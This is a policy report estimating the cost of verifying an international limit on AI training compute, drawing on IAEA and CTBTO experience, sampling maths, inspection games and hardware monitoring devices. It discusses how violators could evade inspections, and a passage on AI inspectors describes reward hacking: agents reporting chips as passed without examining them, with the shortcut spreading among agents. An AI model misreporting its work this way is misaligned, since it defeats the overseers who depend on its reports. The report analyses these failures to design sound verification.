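The biggest difference is how quickly a violation can happen. The IAEA treats a two-year route to a bomb as short, so a visit every few months can catch a violation while it is still under way. A campus of 100,000 H100s, running at 8-bit precision and half its peak speed, performs 10²⁰ operations a second. It would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP common in domestic rules in 12 days. Visits could confirm that the chips were still there, but people or equipment would have to monitor their use continuously.

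Inspectors can also detect a diverted chip more easily than a misused one. Someone who wants a bomb must usually take nuclear material away or process it further, which leaves a gap in the accounts or a change in the plant. But a company can run a forbidden training job on declared chips without moving any of them, and an inspector who counted every rack the next morning would find nothing wrong. The IAEA's methods are therefore little help in checking how owners use their chips.

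Nuclear inspectors can detect radiation, but chips have no equivalent signature. A detector can confirm what a closed container holds, and uranium particles cling to surfaces for years. The IAEA collected 633 environmental samples in 2024 and was still pressing Iran to explain uranium particles at two undeclared places. A running data centre gives off a lot of heat, but a switched-off chip in a crate emits nothing distinctive. Once a secret cluster has been removed, the empty hall looks like any other warehouse. Inspectors would therefore have to reach suspicious sites quickly and would depend heavily on tips from intelligence services. A chip inspectorate would not need the laboratories on which the IAEA spends €12.6 million, but it would spend part of that saving on opening sample chips to look for tampering.

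Nuclear sites also change slowly. In 2024 the number of facilities and locations under IAEA safeguards grew by 1.5 per cent and the amount of material by 1.9 per cent. Even this small growth led Massimo Aparo, the head of safeguards, to predict in the IAEA's summary of that year's work that the workload would keep growing.

The stock of AI compute, by contrast, grew 2.6-fold in a year, and technicians open racks whenever a part fails, breaking any seal on the door. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA wrote or revised its inspection plans for 15 states. If a compute inspectorate worked at that pace, its plans would often be out of date because owners would have refitted their buildings since the plans were written.

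Secrecy would cause the most trouble in the United States and China, which together hold more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA applies safeguards there only to material in selected facilities that they have volunteered, so it has never had to inspect either country thoroughly. Data centres hold customers' private data and trained models worth billions of dollars, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of looking for both. Owners would want to cover screens, approve equipment and escort every visitor, which would add to the host's costs and slow each visit.

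This suggests using permanent teams at the largest campuses, an arrangement closer to the INF Treaty's monitoring of factory gates than to the IAEA's periodic visits. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock takes about 11 people. Adding 11 support staff makes a team of 22, which would cost about $7 million a year at the IAEA's full cost of about $320,000 per employee. Teams at all 120 of the largest campuses would cost about $840 million a year, $500 million more than the periodic visits they would replace. If each team cost as much as monitoring a factory gate did in the Cold War, the total would be between $3 billion and $9 billion.

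The lower figure is probably closer to what the teams themselves would cost. A data centre already has fences, guards and cameras, and a post in Texas or Ohio is easier to staff than one outside a Soviet missile plant. But the factory-gate price shows how much mutual suspicion can add, especially if Washington and Beijing each insist on their own team.

Higher pay could also raise the cost. The inspectors would need to understand how companies train large models, and AI companies pay people with that knowledge far more than international organisations do. If the new body had to pay its staff 50 per cent more than the IAEA does, and salaries made up the same 74 per cent of its spending, its total costs would rise by 37 per cent. The $1.5 billion programme of visits would then cost about $2.1 billion.

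## How many checks are enough, and how much AI can save on inspection

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip in a data centre, because a fairly small random sample will probably reveal a large violation. Sample size largely determines how many inspectors a regime needs, and AI could make some of their work cheaper.

### How large the sample has to be

Suppose a site has N chips on its register and the owner has secretly removed or misused d of them. Inspectors pick n chips at random and ask to see each one. Each of those d chips has a 1 − n/N chance of being left out of the sample. The inspectors find nothing only if all d are left out, and the chance of that is about (1 − n/N)^d. This approximation slightly overstates the chance that they find nothing.

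If b is the chance of failure that the inspectors will accept, they can set the expression equal to b and solve for n:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 (n) to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it (b = 0.05). One missing chip is enough to show that something is wrong, and the inspectors can then count the rest.

Unless d is very small, the formula is close to 3N/d for 95 per cent detection. The number of checks therefore depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. A site with a million chips, 10,000 of them missing, also needs about 300 checks. Small diversions take many more checks to find.

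| Chips missing out of 100,000 | Checks for 95% detection | Share of all chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2,950 | 3% |
| 16 | 17,100 | 17% |
| 1 | 95,000 | 95% |

Sampling works well against someone who needs thousands of chips, but it is a poor way to enforce MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside declared sites. Inspectors would have to check about a sixth of a large campus to notice that 16 chips were missing. A complete electronic inventory, backed by seals, would work better.

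Inspectors need to spread their 300 checks across the building, which means opening about 270 of its 1,400 racks. Each rack holds 72 chips, so they could check 288 chips by opening only four racks. But if the owner had emptied 14 whole racks, removing about 1,000 chips, inspectors who opened only four would miss the removal 96 per cent of the time.

The formula also assumes that a check always exposes a bad chip. That is nearly true of reading a serial number, but tampering is harder to spot. If inspectors recognise a tampered chip only half the time, they need twice as many checks. The sample also comes only from chips on the register, so even a large one cannot uncover a secret site of undeclared chips.

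### Sampling for evidence of forbidden training

A chip in the right rack can still be doing forbidden work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to sample for misuse as well. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) At random moments, software built into each chip would save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory. It would also store a hash, a short fingerprint that matches only that copy. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

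Inspectors would then choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering. The owner would have to match each fingerprint to a recorded run, and the two sides would verify that the recorded training produces that fingerprint. One chip with evidence of a forbidden run would be enough to expose it. A determined state could defeat the chip's software, but most such attacks physically damage the chip, and Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the damage.

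The calculation resembles the one for missing chips. A training run of a given size needs some minimum number of chips, which takes the place of d. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and that inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. About 95 per cent of the chips involved would save at least one copy in any 30-day period. The formula then reduces to

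checks per year ≈ 884 × C / R

where C is the number of H100-equivalents in the stock and R is the number of days the run would take on a single H100. The 884 is 365 × ln(10) / 0.95. The length of the run drops out, because a slower run uses fewer chips but exposes each of them to more rounds of sampling.

Shavit calculated that catching training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip checks a year if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The world's running stock probably passed that level of computing power, equal to 30 million H100s, during 2026. The table applies the same method to 40 million H100-equivalents, with each inspector costing $1 million a year, roughly the IAEA's total safeguards spending per inspector.

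| Limit on training (FLOP) | Checks a year | Inspectors | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 31,000 | 31 | $30 million |
| 10²⁵ | 310,000 | 310 | $300 million |
| 10²⁴ | 3.1 million | 3,100 | $3 billion |

Enforcing the 10²⁶ FLOP limit common in domestic rules would cost very little, and enforcing MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost a hundred times as much. The figures apply to runs of at least twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run reaches the limit is not proof of a violation. Catching runs that barely exceed the limit would take more checks.

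At a rate of 1,000 chips a year, or five per working day, the simpler sample of 300 checks takes 60 working days. The 150 field days a year assumed earlier for each of the largest campuses would cover two and a half rounds.

There are serious practical obstacles. Every chip would need the logging software, and Scher and colleagues expect mechanisms that rival states could trust to take years to develop and install. AI chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no simple way to distinguish these from training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and a violator would want to use those. Several companies could also pool small shares of their chips for one forbidden run. Sampling the whole world's stock together, as the table assumes, deals with that problem but requires every major owner to take part.

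Sampling is also slow. A campus of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 28 hours, and inspectors might find the evidence a month later. They could catch a large run partway through by looking for smaller ones, but only if the large run lasted weeks. Sampling works against fast runs mainly by making punishment likely.

### When the owner can choose how to cheat

An owner who wants to cheat will use what they know about how the inspectors work to choose where, when and how much to cheat. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a chapter in a handbook of game theory, surveys the mathematics of this problem. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces another party who may break a rule, and each tries to choose the best response to the other.

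If inspectors check the same share of chips at every site, the owner has no safer place to cheat. Suppose an owner has two campuses with 50,000 chips each, and the inspectors can make 300 checks in total. If they make them all at one campus, the owner will take chips from the other. If they make 150 at each, they have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that 1,000 chips are missing, whether the owner took them from one campus or both.

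The same reasoning applies to dates. If inspectors visit on six fixed days a year, an owner who knows the dates can run a forbidden job for a week without risk. If they choose six days at random, they have an 11 per cent chance of arriving during that week. Quotas create a similar weakness. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year, and once inspectors have used the last one, a violator can act freely until the next year. The inspectors would therefore have to hold some back, and would often end the year with visits unused.

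The detection probability a regime needs depends on what a violator stands to gain and lose. If cheating brings a gain g when it succeeds and a loss L when it fails, a violator can expect to lose by cheating if the detection probability is above g/(g + L). When the loss is four times the gain, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough, which takes 22 checks of the 100,000 chips. A 95 per cent chance deters anyone whose gain is less than 19 times the loss.

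A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might think the gain was larger than that, so deterring it might require a higher chance of detection. Raising that chance from 95 to 99.9 per cent adds little to the cost, because it takes about 690 checks instead of 300. Finding a diversion a tenth the size takes ten times as many checks, so the cost depends much more on the size of violation the regime must catch than on how certain it must be of catching it.

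In inspection games, the inspector also has a reason to commit in advance. If both sides choose in secret, the usual result is that the inspected party sometimes cheats and the inspector sometimes checks, because an inspector who expected perfect compliance would save money by not checking. An inspector who publicly commits to a high enough rate of checks, while keeping the dates and places secret, can make compliance the better choice every time. The commitment has to be believable, so the regime must keep paying for inspections even in years when inspectors find nothing.

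### What the IAEA has automated so far

The best evidence of AI's effect on inspection comes from reviewing camera footage. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* (Thomas, Passerini and colleagues, 2021) reports that inspectors at some nuclear sites needed several person-days to review one month of video. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on about 1,900 pictures to find the casks that carry spent nuclear fuel. On 475 other pictures, it scored 92.9 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed casks and false alarms.

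*Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that fits this kind of network into inspectors' normal work. Cameras at Canadian-designed reactors send their pictures to the IAEA's servers. The network marks each movement of a cask from the cooling pond to dry storage, and the software fills in part of a report. An inspector still decides what each event means. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA authorised this type of review at seven Canadian facilities and validated it for one in Japan. The agency called the saving in inspectors' time substantial but gave no figure.

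The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that a similar tool used by European Union inspectors can cut the events needing manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11, or by 98 per cent. The saving in hours may be smaller, because the 11 remaining events are probably the ones that take longest to examine. If an inspector needs 20 minutes for each of those 11 and one minute for each of the other 689, the tool cuts the work from about 15 hours to just under four.

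Inspectors would also want to check some of the 689 events that the tool had set aside. If 5 per cent of them, or 34, were wrongly dismissed, the sampling formula shows that inspectors would need to check 58 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would then review 69 events in total, a reduction of 90 per cent. If only one event were wrongly dismissed, they would need to check 655 to have the same chance of finding it, which would remove nearly all of the saving.

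Remote data transmission saves trips by sending readings from cameras and sensors straight to the IAEA's offices. The IAEA estimated that this saved about 277 inspector-days in 2010, equal to roughly 2 per cent of the days inspectors spent in the field in 2023. The number of connected instruments has grown since 2010, so the saving is probably larger now.

Robots have taken longer. The IAEA held a robotics contest in 2017 with twelve prototypes. It led to a floating device that crosses a storage pond and photographs the faint blue glow of spent fuel, which inspectors use to confirm that the fuel is there. Sokolov, Finker and colleagues call it the first robot in regular use at IAEA inspections in *Exploring the Future of Robotic Applications for IAEA Safeguards Verification* (2024). They also see new promise in ground robots. Such robots might suit data centres, which have level floors and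 long rows of similar racks, though a robot that reads labels cannot easily take a server apart.

The IAEA has also introduced a language-model chatbot, which runs on the agency's own computers, without an outside connection, to protect confidential information. So far it mostly helps with administration.

Installing this kind of equipment in existing buildings is expensive and takes time. Canada and the IAEA are adding cameras and sensors at Canadian reactors so that fewer inspectors have to attend when operators move spent fuel. In *Canada's Experience with Safeguards-By-Design (SBD) for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)*, Kanasewich expects the project to take five years and cost several million dollars. The project may reduce the need for about 30 unannounced inspections a year.

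At the IAEA's full average cost of about $86,000 per field check, 30 inspections a year cost about $2.6 million. Avoiding them would save less than that, because the agency has an office in Canada and would still pay for its headquarters. Reactors of the same basic type also needed different equipment. Data centres vary at least as much, so it would be cheaper to design the monitoring into new ones.

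Automation has not yet made the IAEA much cheaper to run. For 2026 and 2027 together, the IAEA identified €4.4 million of savings across all its programmes, about 0.5 per cent of its operational budget, and put the money back into other work. Members of a compute inspectorate might also choose to reinvest savings. If AI halved the cost of a check, they might double the number of checks instead of spending less.

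### How far AI could lower the bill

A simple rule shows why large savings on one task can have a small effect overall. If AI makes a share f of the costs s times cheaper, the share of the original bill that remains is

1 − f + f/s

With f at 0.5 and s at 10, 55 per cent of the cost remains. Suppose video review makes up 5 per cent of an inspectorate's costs. Even if its cost fell by a factor of 64, as the number of events did in the European example, total costs would fall by less than 5 per cent. Once s is fairly large, the saving depends much more on f than on s.

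One way to estimate f is to use the IAEA's 2026 verification budget. No public data show how much of the work under each budget item AI could do, so the percentages below are judgements. They are highest for analysis and paperwork and lowest for laboratories and equipment.

| Part of the budget | € million | Share AI could do | € million AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions that carry out inspections | 68.6 | 50% | 34.3 |
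| Instruments | 25.0 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Information and communication technology | 18.2 | 50% | 9.1 |
| Management and shared services | 18.0 | 40% | 7.2 |
| Information analysis | 14.4 | 80% | 11.5 |
| Laboratory analysis | 12.6 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Concepts and planning | 9.5 | 50% | 4.8 |
| Special projects and other verification | 5.1 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Total | 171.4 | 44% | 75.4 |

The inspection divisions get a 50 per cent saving because AI could do much of their preparation, record-checking and report-writing, but not the travel or the meetings with governments.

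If the true percentages are half those in the table, f is 22 per cent. If they are one and a half times those in the table, capped at 100 per cent, f is 64 per cent.

| Share of costs AI could do (f) | Remaining bill if that work becomes 3 times cheaper | 10 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 85% | 80% | 78% |
| 44% | 71% | 60% | 56% |
| 64% | 57% | 42% | 36% |

In the middle estimate, a tenfold improvement would cut the cost of the $1.5 billion programme of visits, which covers sites down to MIRI's limit, to 60 per cent, or about $900 million. The range is $640 million to $1.2 billion. A tenfold improvement is harder to achieve than it might seem, because the price of the AI work has to include the computers it runs on and the people who check its results.

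Access would remain expensive however capable AI became, because somebody has to negotiate the right to enter, accompany the inspectors and open the racks. Owners who refuse to admit inspectors could send the selected chips to a neutral site, as Shavit suggests, but they would have to pay for transport and lost computing time.

Disputes could become more expensive. If one check in a thousand wrongly suggested a violation, 310,000 checks a year would produce 310 false accusations. Specialists would have to investigate each one, and diplomats might have to settle some. If AI made checks cheap enough to run more of them, there would be more disputes too.

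### Whether AI inspectors could replace nearly all the staff

Some people would consider these savings far too modest. Current AI systems can match serial numbers, read logs and compare reports, and their attention does not lapse during hours of surveillance video. If AI could do 95 per cent of an inspectorate's work at a hundredth of the cost, the $1.5 billion programme would cost about $90 million, or 6 per cent of the original amount.

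Field work alone makes that figure implausible for now. The programme needs 80,200 days in the field, equivalent to 400 full-time jobs, excluding travel. If AI did nearly all the paperwork and each inspector could spend 120 days a year at sites instead of 52, the programme would need about 670 inspectors instead of 1,500. At $320,000 each, they would cost $214 million, excluding instruments, software and management. Capable robots, or cameras that both sides trusted, could reduce the number of inspectors further.

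Reliability is a harder problem. Experts at an IAEA workshop in January 2025 concluded that AI could not replace inspectors or analysts and that people must check its output, according to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025). Some of their reasons are now dated, such as the claim that AI finds patterns in data and does not reason, which is hard to reconcile with what the systems of late 2026 can do. But the workshop summary also warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can behave in unintended ways, and this still matters for inspection.

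An AI inspector might learn to get credit for inspections by cheating, which is called reward hacking. For example, it might report that a chip had passed without examining it, especially if nobody checked its reports. If several agents worked together and could see one another's results, one agent's shortcut might spread to the rest.

This kind of failure would undermine the sampling formula. If a third of AI inspectors invented their results independently of one another, the regime could compensate by making about 450 checks instead of 300. But if cheating spreads, all the inspectors may fail together. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the whole group has learned to approve chips without examining them, the chance of detecting a violation is at most 90 per cent, however many checks the group reports.

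An inspectorate could reduce this risk by keeping its AI agents apart and using models from different developers. It could also test them by planting fake violations. If an AI inspector found 300 out of 300 randomly chosen fakes, its managers could be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than 1 per cent of violations of that kind. They would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and a clever violator would try something unlike the fakes. Human inspectors can also be careless or corrupt, so they ought to face similar tests.

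The choice of model would be a political problem as well. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and makes some of the leading models, so an inspectorate that used those models would be checking Google's data centres with Google's AI. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a finding by the other's model that it had broken the treaty. Each side could run its own model on the same evidence at little extra cost, which would make MIRI's three parallel verification efforts more affordable. If the models disagreed, people both governments trusted would have to examine the chips and decide.

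## Fixed instruments: the nuclear-test monitoring network and devices in data centres

Inspectors who visit a data centre every couple of months cannot see what its chips do between visits, so a compute regime would also need permanently installed instruments. The CTBTO has operated a worldwide network of instruments for about 25 years, and its accounts show what such a network costs to build, run and replace.

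### What the test-ban network costs to run

The International Monitoring System will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries when it is complete. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations measure sound in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 stations and 14 laboratories were certified by the end of 2025. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, writes in *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future* (2026) that the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT. That is about 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

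The CTBTO's budget for 2026 is about $148 million, at $1.15 to the euro. Member states pay $80.6 million of it in dollars and €58.7 million in euros. The CTBTO gives the total as $139.3 million because it adds the two amounts as if a euro were worth a dollar. In 2025 it spent more than its budget, partly by using money left over from earlier years.

| Basis | Total | Cost per facility |
|---|---|---|
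| 2026 budget, all 337 planned facilities | $139.3 million | $413,000 |
| 2026 budget, 307 certified facilities | $139.3 million | $454,000 |
| The same, with euros at $1.15 | $148.1 million | $482,000 |
| 2025 spending, 307 certified facilities | $158.0 million | $515,000 |

The CTBTO had 325 staff at the end of 2025. The division that looks after the stations had 78, the data centre in Vienna had 103, and another 33 were preparing for inspections. About a third of the staff worked in administration, law, outreach and similar jobs.

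Some of the network's costs fall outside the budget. Host countries are supposed to maintain the 120 auxiliary seismic stations themselves, and the European Union and several governments help those that cannot afford to. The United States has donated software for the data centre. The budget also does not cover actual inspections, because the treaty is not in force. 44 named states must ratify it first, and the United States and China are among those that have signed but not ratified it. Both still host stations, so rival powers can share a monitoring network before they ratify the treaty.

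### Why a finished network still needs rebuilding

The CTBTO's member states provided about $3.15 billion from 1997 to 2025, according to the organisation's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Only $558 million of this, or 18 per cent, went into the fund for installing and upgrading stations. The CTBTO brochure *Disaster risk management and promoting human welfare* (2024) describes the monitoring system as a one-billion-dollar investment, a round figure that presumably includes some costs outside the fund.

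The $558 million is also a recurring cost, because a station's sensors, computers, power supplies and communications equipment wear out or become obsolete. Replacing everything every 20 years would cost an average of $28 million a year. If prices have risen by half since the CTBTO bought the average item, the figure is $42 million, or 30 per cent of the current budget. In 2025 the organisation spent $23.5 million from its capital fund. The estimates are rough, since the fund has already paid for some replacements and equipment lifetimes vary. But they suggest that a network can appear affordable for its first 20 years because little of its equipment has needed replacing.

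The CTBTO reached much the same conclusion when it studied its needs for the 20 years from 2026. Perez Campos and Grobbelaar (2025), in *The development of a long term strategy*, reported a "critical funding gap". Their life-cycle chart appears to show 36 per cent of stations at the replacement stage. Spare parts for old equipment are running out, and some suppliers may disappear. Many stations are of similar age, so several could fail together. Delaying replacement raises the eventual bill, because obsolete equipment costs more to maintain.

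In *Sustainment of the International Monitoring System*, Pérez Campos (2025) calls the backlog of equipment kept past its planned life "technical debt", a term from software engineering. When the CTBTO changes an important part of a station, it has to revalidate the station, which means checking it again. Her charts show that 60 of 273 stations have been revalidated, which suggests that most have never had a major replacement.

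Work has since picked up. In 2025 the CTBTO had 62 replacement projects under way and finished 13 of them. At 13 a year, completing one project for each of the 293 certified stations and 26 certified systems for detecting radioactive gases would take about 25 years. More than 130 stations also needed maintenance or technical help that year.

Engineers decide what to replace first by dividing each station into subsystems and giving each a risk score. Doury, Ketata and Kramer explain in *Modelling IMS seismic and infrasound networks sustainment needs* that the chance of failure depends on the equipment's age as a share of its expected life. The damage a failure would do depends on whether anyone still makes the part and how many other sensors the station has. The engineers combine the scores and assign each replacement to a two-year budget period. Computers are due for replacement several times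 in 20 years. Planning this way spreads the cost more evenly, which matters for a network meant to last. Pérez Campos told a conference she would like to "preserve" it "for eternity", according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* (2025).

A seismic network can tolerate some failures. In 2024 the certified stations supplied between 84 and 98 per cent of the data expected of them, depending on the type of station. Pérez Campos also reports how precisely the network located North Korea's six nuclear tests. The area of uncertainty fell from 880 square kilometres in 2006, with 180 facilities installed, to 109 in 2017, with 304, but the 2017 explosion was also far stronger. The tests of February 2013 and January 2016 were similar in strength, so they make a fairer comparison. Between them the network grew from 286 to 301 facilities, and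 the area of uncertainty rose from 181 to 193 square kilometres. The last few stations therefore added little precision at that site, though they may matter more elsewhere.

### Automatic analysis and the people it still needs

The main problem for the monitoring network's data centre is that almost none of the events it detects are nuclear tests. Its final bulletin listed 815,005 events from 2000 to 2024, of which nearly all were earthquakes and only six were nuclear tests. Software detects signals at each station and groups those from the same event. Analysts then correct the resulting list, remove false events and add missed ones.

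The older matching program searches a grid covering the Earth for places and times that would explain groups of signals. Its successor, NET-VISA, uses a statistical model of how earthquakes and explosions produce signals. It estimates from past records how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and location, and how often the station produces false signals. It then looks for the set of events that best explains what every station did or did not detect. It tests a possible event by dividing the probability of the signals if the event happened by their probability if they were noise, and drops the event if the result is below one.

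NET-VISA clearly improved detection but also gave analysts more work. In operation from mid-2018 to mid-2019, it found 86 per cent of the events in the final bulletin, compared with 70 per cent for the older program. About half of the events on each program's list had no match in the bulletin, so analysts still had many to reject. After they started using NET-VISA's suggestions in 2018, they also confirmed about seven more events a day.

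*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, by Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, describes a test of a newer version trained on about ten years of data instead of a few months. The additional data raised its match with the analysts' list from 77 to 78 per cent. The percentage is lower than in 2018–19 because this list includes smaller events. The list has averaged 112 events a day since 2000, so about 25 a day would be missing from the automatic results. The developers count a missed event as roughly ten times as bad as a false one. A compute monitor would probably use similar weights, and would have to pay people to check the extra false alarms.

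Analysts search for missed events in several ways, including checking NET-VISA's suggestions and reading the signals themselves. Ali and Alamneh report in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* that these searches supply about 17 per cent of the final bulletin. Most of the additions are below magnitude 4. Treaty monitoring needs the most care with small events, since North Korea's first test measured only 4.1.

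Researchers began work on NET-VISA in 2009, but the CTBTO's technical working group did not approve it as the starting point for analysts' reviews until 2025. Current AI could probably do much more of this work, but the savings would be limited because people would still have to repair undersea cables and ship parts to remote islands. The data centre employs 32 per cent of the staff, so automating half of its work would reduce total staff by 16 per cent.

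### Why chips need more instruments than explosions

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, so about 300 stations can cover the planet. The network's cost depends on the size of the Earth and hardly at all on how many laboratories or weapons a country has. A chip gives off no signal that a distant station could recognise, so a monitor would need instruments in every data centre, and perhaps in every rack.

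At the CTBTO's annual cost of $454,000 per certified facility, equipping and supporting each site like one station would cost $54 million a year for the 120 largest campuses and $227 million for the 500 sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. It would cost $2.4 billion a year for the 5,200 sites left under MIRI's limit after small clusters move into shared halls. But a large campus would need many more instruments than a seismic station has. The estimates below therefore use a campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents, with about 40,000 recent chips in 560 racks, and assume that the devices last four years, the same as the chips they monitor.

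### Checking where chips are

Location checks are the cheapest of the devices and the closest to ready. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,000 kilometres of cable away, because the signal has to travel there and back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that replies to several servers narrow down the area.

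Delaying a reply can only make a chip look further away. An owner who slowed the replies would therefore produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that engineers have built a basic version for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer describes systems whose chips regularly confirm that they are still together, although this does not show where they are. Another approach is to recognise a chip by tiny physical differences in its hardware, so that its identity does not depend only on a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel correctly re-identified up to 100 per cent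 of chips, but only in small tests.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or 8 to 38 cents a year for each of the world's roughly 33 million AI chips.

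The higher estimate is the better guide for a treaty. Export officials mainly need to know which country a chip is in, but treaty monitors need to know that it is at its declared site. One way to check is to put a landmark server at each site. A reply within a tenth of a millisecond means the chip is no more than 10 kilometres away, though the limit is looser in practice because the chip also needs time to prepare its reply. Servers would cost $12.5 million a year for 500 sites and $130 million for 5,200.

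The checks use almost no computing power. Even if a chip stopped work for one second every hour to respond to a check, it would lose only 0.03 per cent of its time.

### Seals and locked enclosures

Monitors also need to know that nobody has altered a chip or the device that tracks it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened it. It could be a seal on a rack door, or a case with sensors that record any break. A tamper-proof enclosure disables the chip when someone breaks in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a version for a whole server that would run only work that complies with the rules.

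Simple seals are ready now, and the IAEA checks tens of thousands of them a year, but the more ambitious designs are not ready yet. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the full version of their report, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of tamper-proof chips as medium and expected them to take one to five years. They rated identity checks on chips as highly feasible within one to three years. They also thought owners could add some kinds of protection to existing chips if technicians had temporary access to them.

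Nobody appears to have published a price for enclosures that rival governments would trust. If enclosures cost $2,000 to $20,000 per rack, equipping the campus would cost $1.1 million to $11 million, or $7 to $70 per chip per year. Even $20,000 is small next to the value of the chips in each rack, about $5.5 million at the 2025 price of an H100.

Enclosures use no computing power, but they slow down repairs. If technicians opened each rack four times a year, there would be about six openings a day across the campus, and somebody would have to watch each one and reseal the rack. A resident team could do this in its normal working hours. Without a resident team, the owner would have to wait for an inspector or rely on a recording. A rack that stood idle for two days at each opening would lose more than 2 per cent of its working time.

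### Network taps

A network tap copies some or all of the data passing through a cable. Monitors could place taps between racks, servers or individual chips, and log a random sample of the traffic. They would compare the sample with the traffic that the owner's declared work should have produced. Heavy traffic between chips would be a sign of training, and sensors on the power supply could provide a separate check. MIRI expects monitors to get better at interpreting these patterns if owners let them study some ordinary work first.

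Monitoring the campus would produce far more data than the CTBTO handles. The CTBTO's whole network sends about 36 gigabytes a day to Vienna. A common data-centre link can carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, enough to carry a day of the CTBTO's data in less than a second. Suppose the campus has one such link per chip, all running at full capacity, and the taps keep one millionth of the traffic. They would then collect 4.3 gigabytes a day from each link and about 173 terabytes from all 40,000, or 4,800 times the CTBTO's daily total. Owners could store that much, but they would not want to send it to a foreign government, so most of the analysis would have to happen on site.

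Monitoring only the links between the cluster and the outside world would need far fewer devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes placing taps on the data centre's external uplink, which carries traffic between the hardware and its owner. The taps would record short fingerprints of the data entering and leaving, and monitors could later check whether the files the owner shows them match the fingerprints.

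Ordinary taps are mature products, but a tap that both the US and Chinese governments had examined and approved is still a research proposal. If the campus had 100 outside links and each vetted tap cost $10,000 to $50,000, these taps would cost $6 to $31 per chip per year. Taps on the internal links could be simpler, but the campus would need 40,000 of them, which at $200 to $1,000 each would cost $50 to $250 per chip per year.

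A tap that only copies data does not slow the chips. A device that also restricts traffic could slow them considerably, depending on the limit and the workload, and some of that slowdown would be deliberate.

### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check whether the owner's records are true by re-running part of a job. They pick a random stretch between two saved versions of the model, called snapshots. They load the first snapshot on machines they trust, repeat the calculation with the recorded data, and compare the result with the second. Chips round numbers differently when they add them in a different order, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. Researchers have studied the method since at least 2021, but no government uses it to enforce a treaty.

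The share of computing that re-running uses is

k × s / W

where k is the number of samples a year, s is the computing in each sample, and W is all the computing the site does in a year. Suppose inspectors take 300 samples a month, enough for a 95 per cent chance of finding a problem if 1 per cent of the records are false. That makes 3,600 samples a year. Suppose also that each job runs on 100 racks. If each sample covers one minute of work, the total is 6,000 rack-hours, or 0.12 per cent of the 4.9 million rack-hours the campus has in a year. If each sample covers an hour, the share is 7.3 per cent.

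The length of each sample therefore matters as much as the number of samples. Short samples require frequent snapshots, which take up storage and can interrupt training. Owners already save snapshots so they can restart after a fault, but probably not every minute.

Inspectors could repeat the sampled work on one trusted rack of their own instead of 100, provided its software could work through the model in parts. The rack would take about 100 minutes to repeat a minute of work, so all 3,600 samples would keep it busy for about two-thirds of the year. Its chips would lose about $1.4 million in value a year, or $35 for each chip on the campus. Customers' work would be harder to sample because the records would contain their private data.

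Re-running logged work can show that it is genuine, but taps and power sensors would have to detect any work that the owner left out of the log. A monitoring regime would therefore probably need several of these devices together.

### What the devices would cost together

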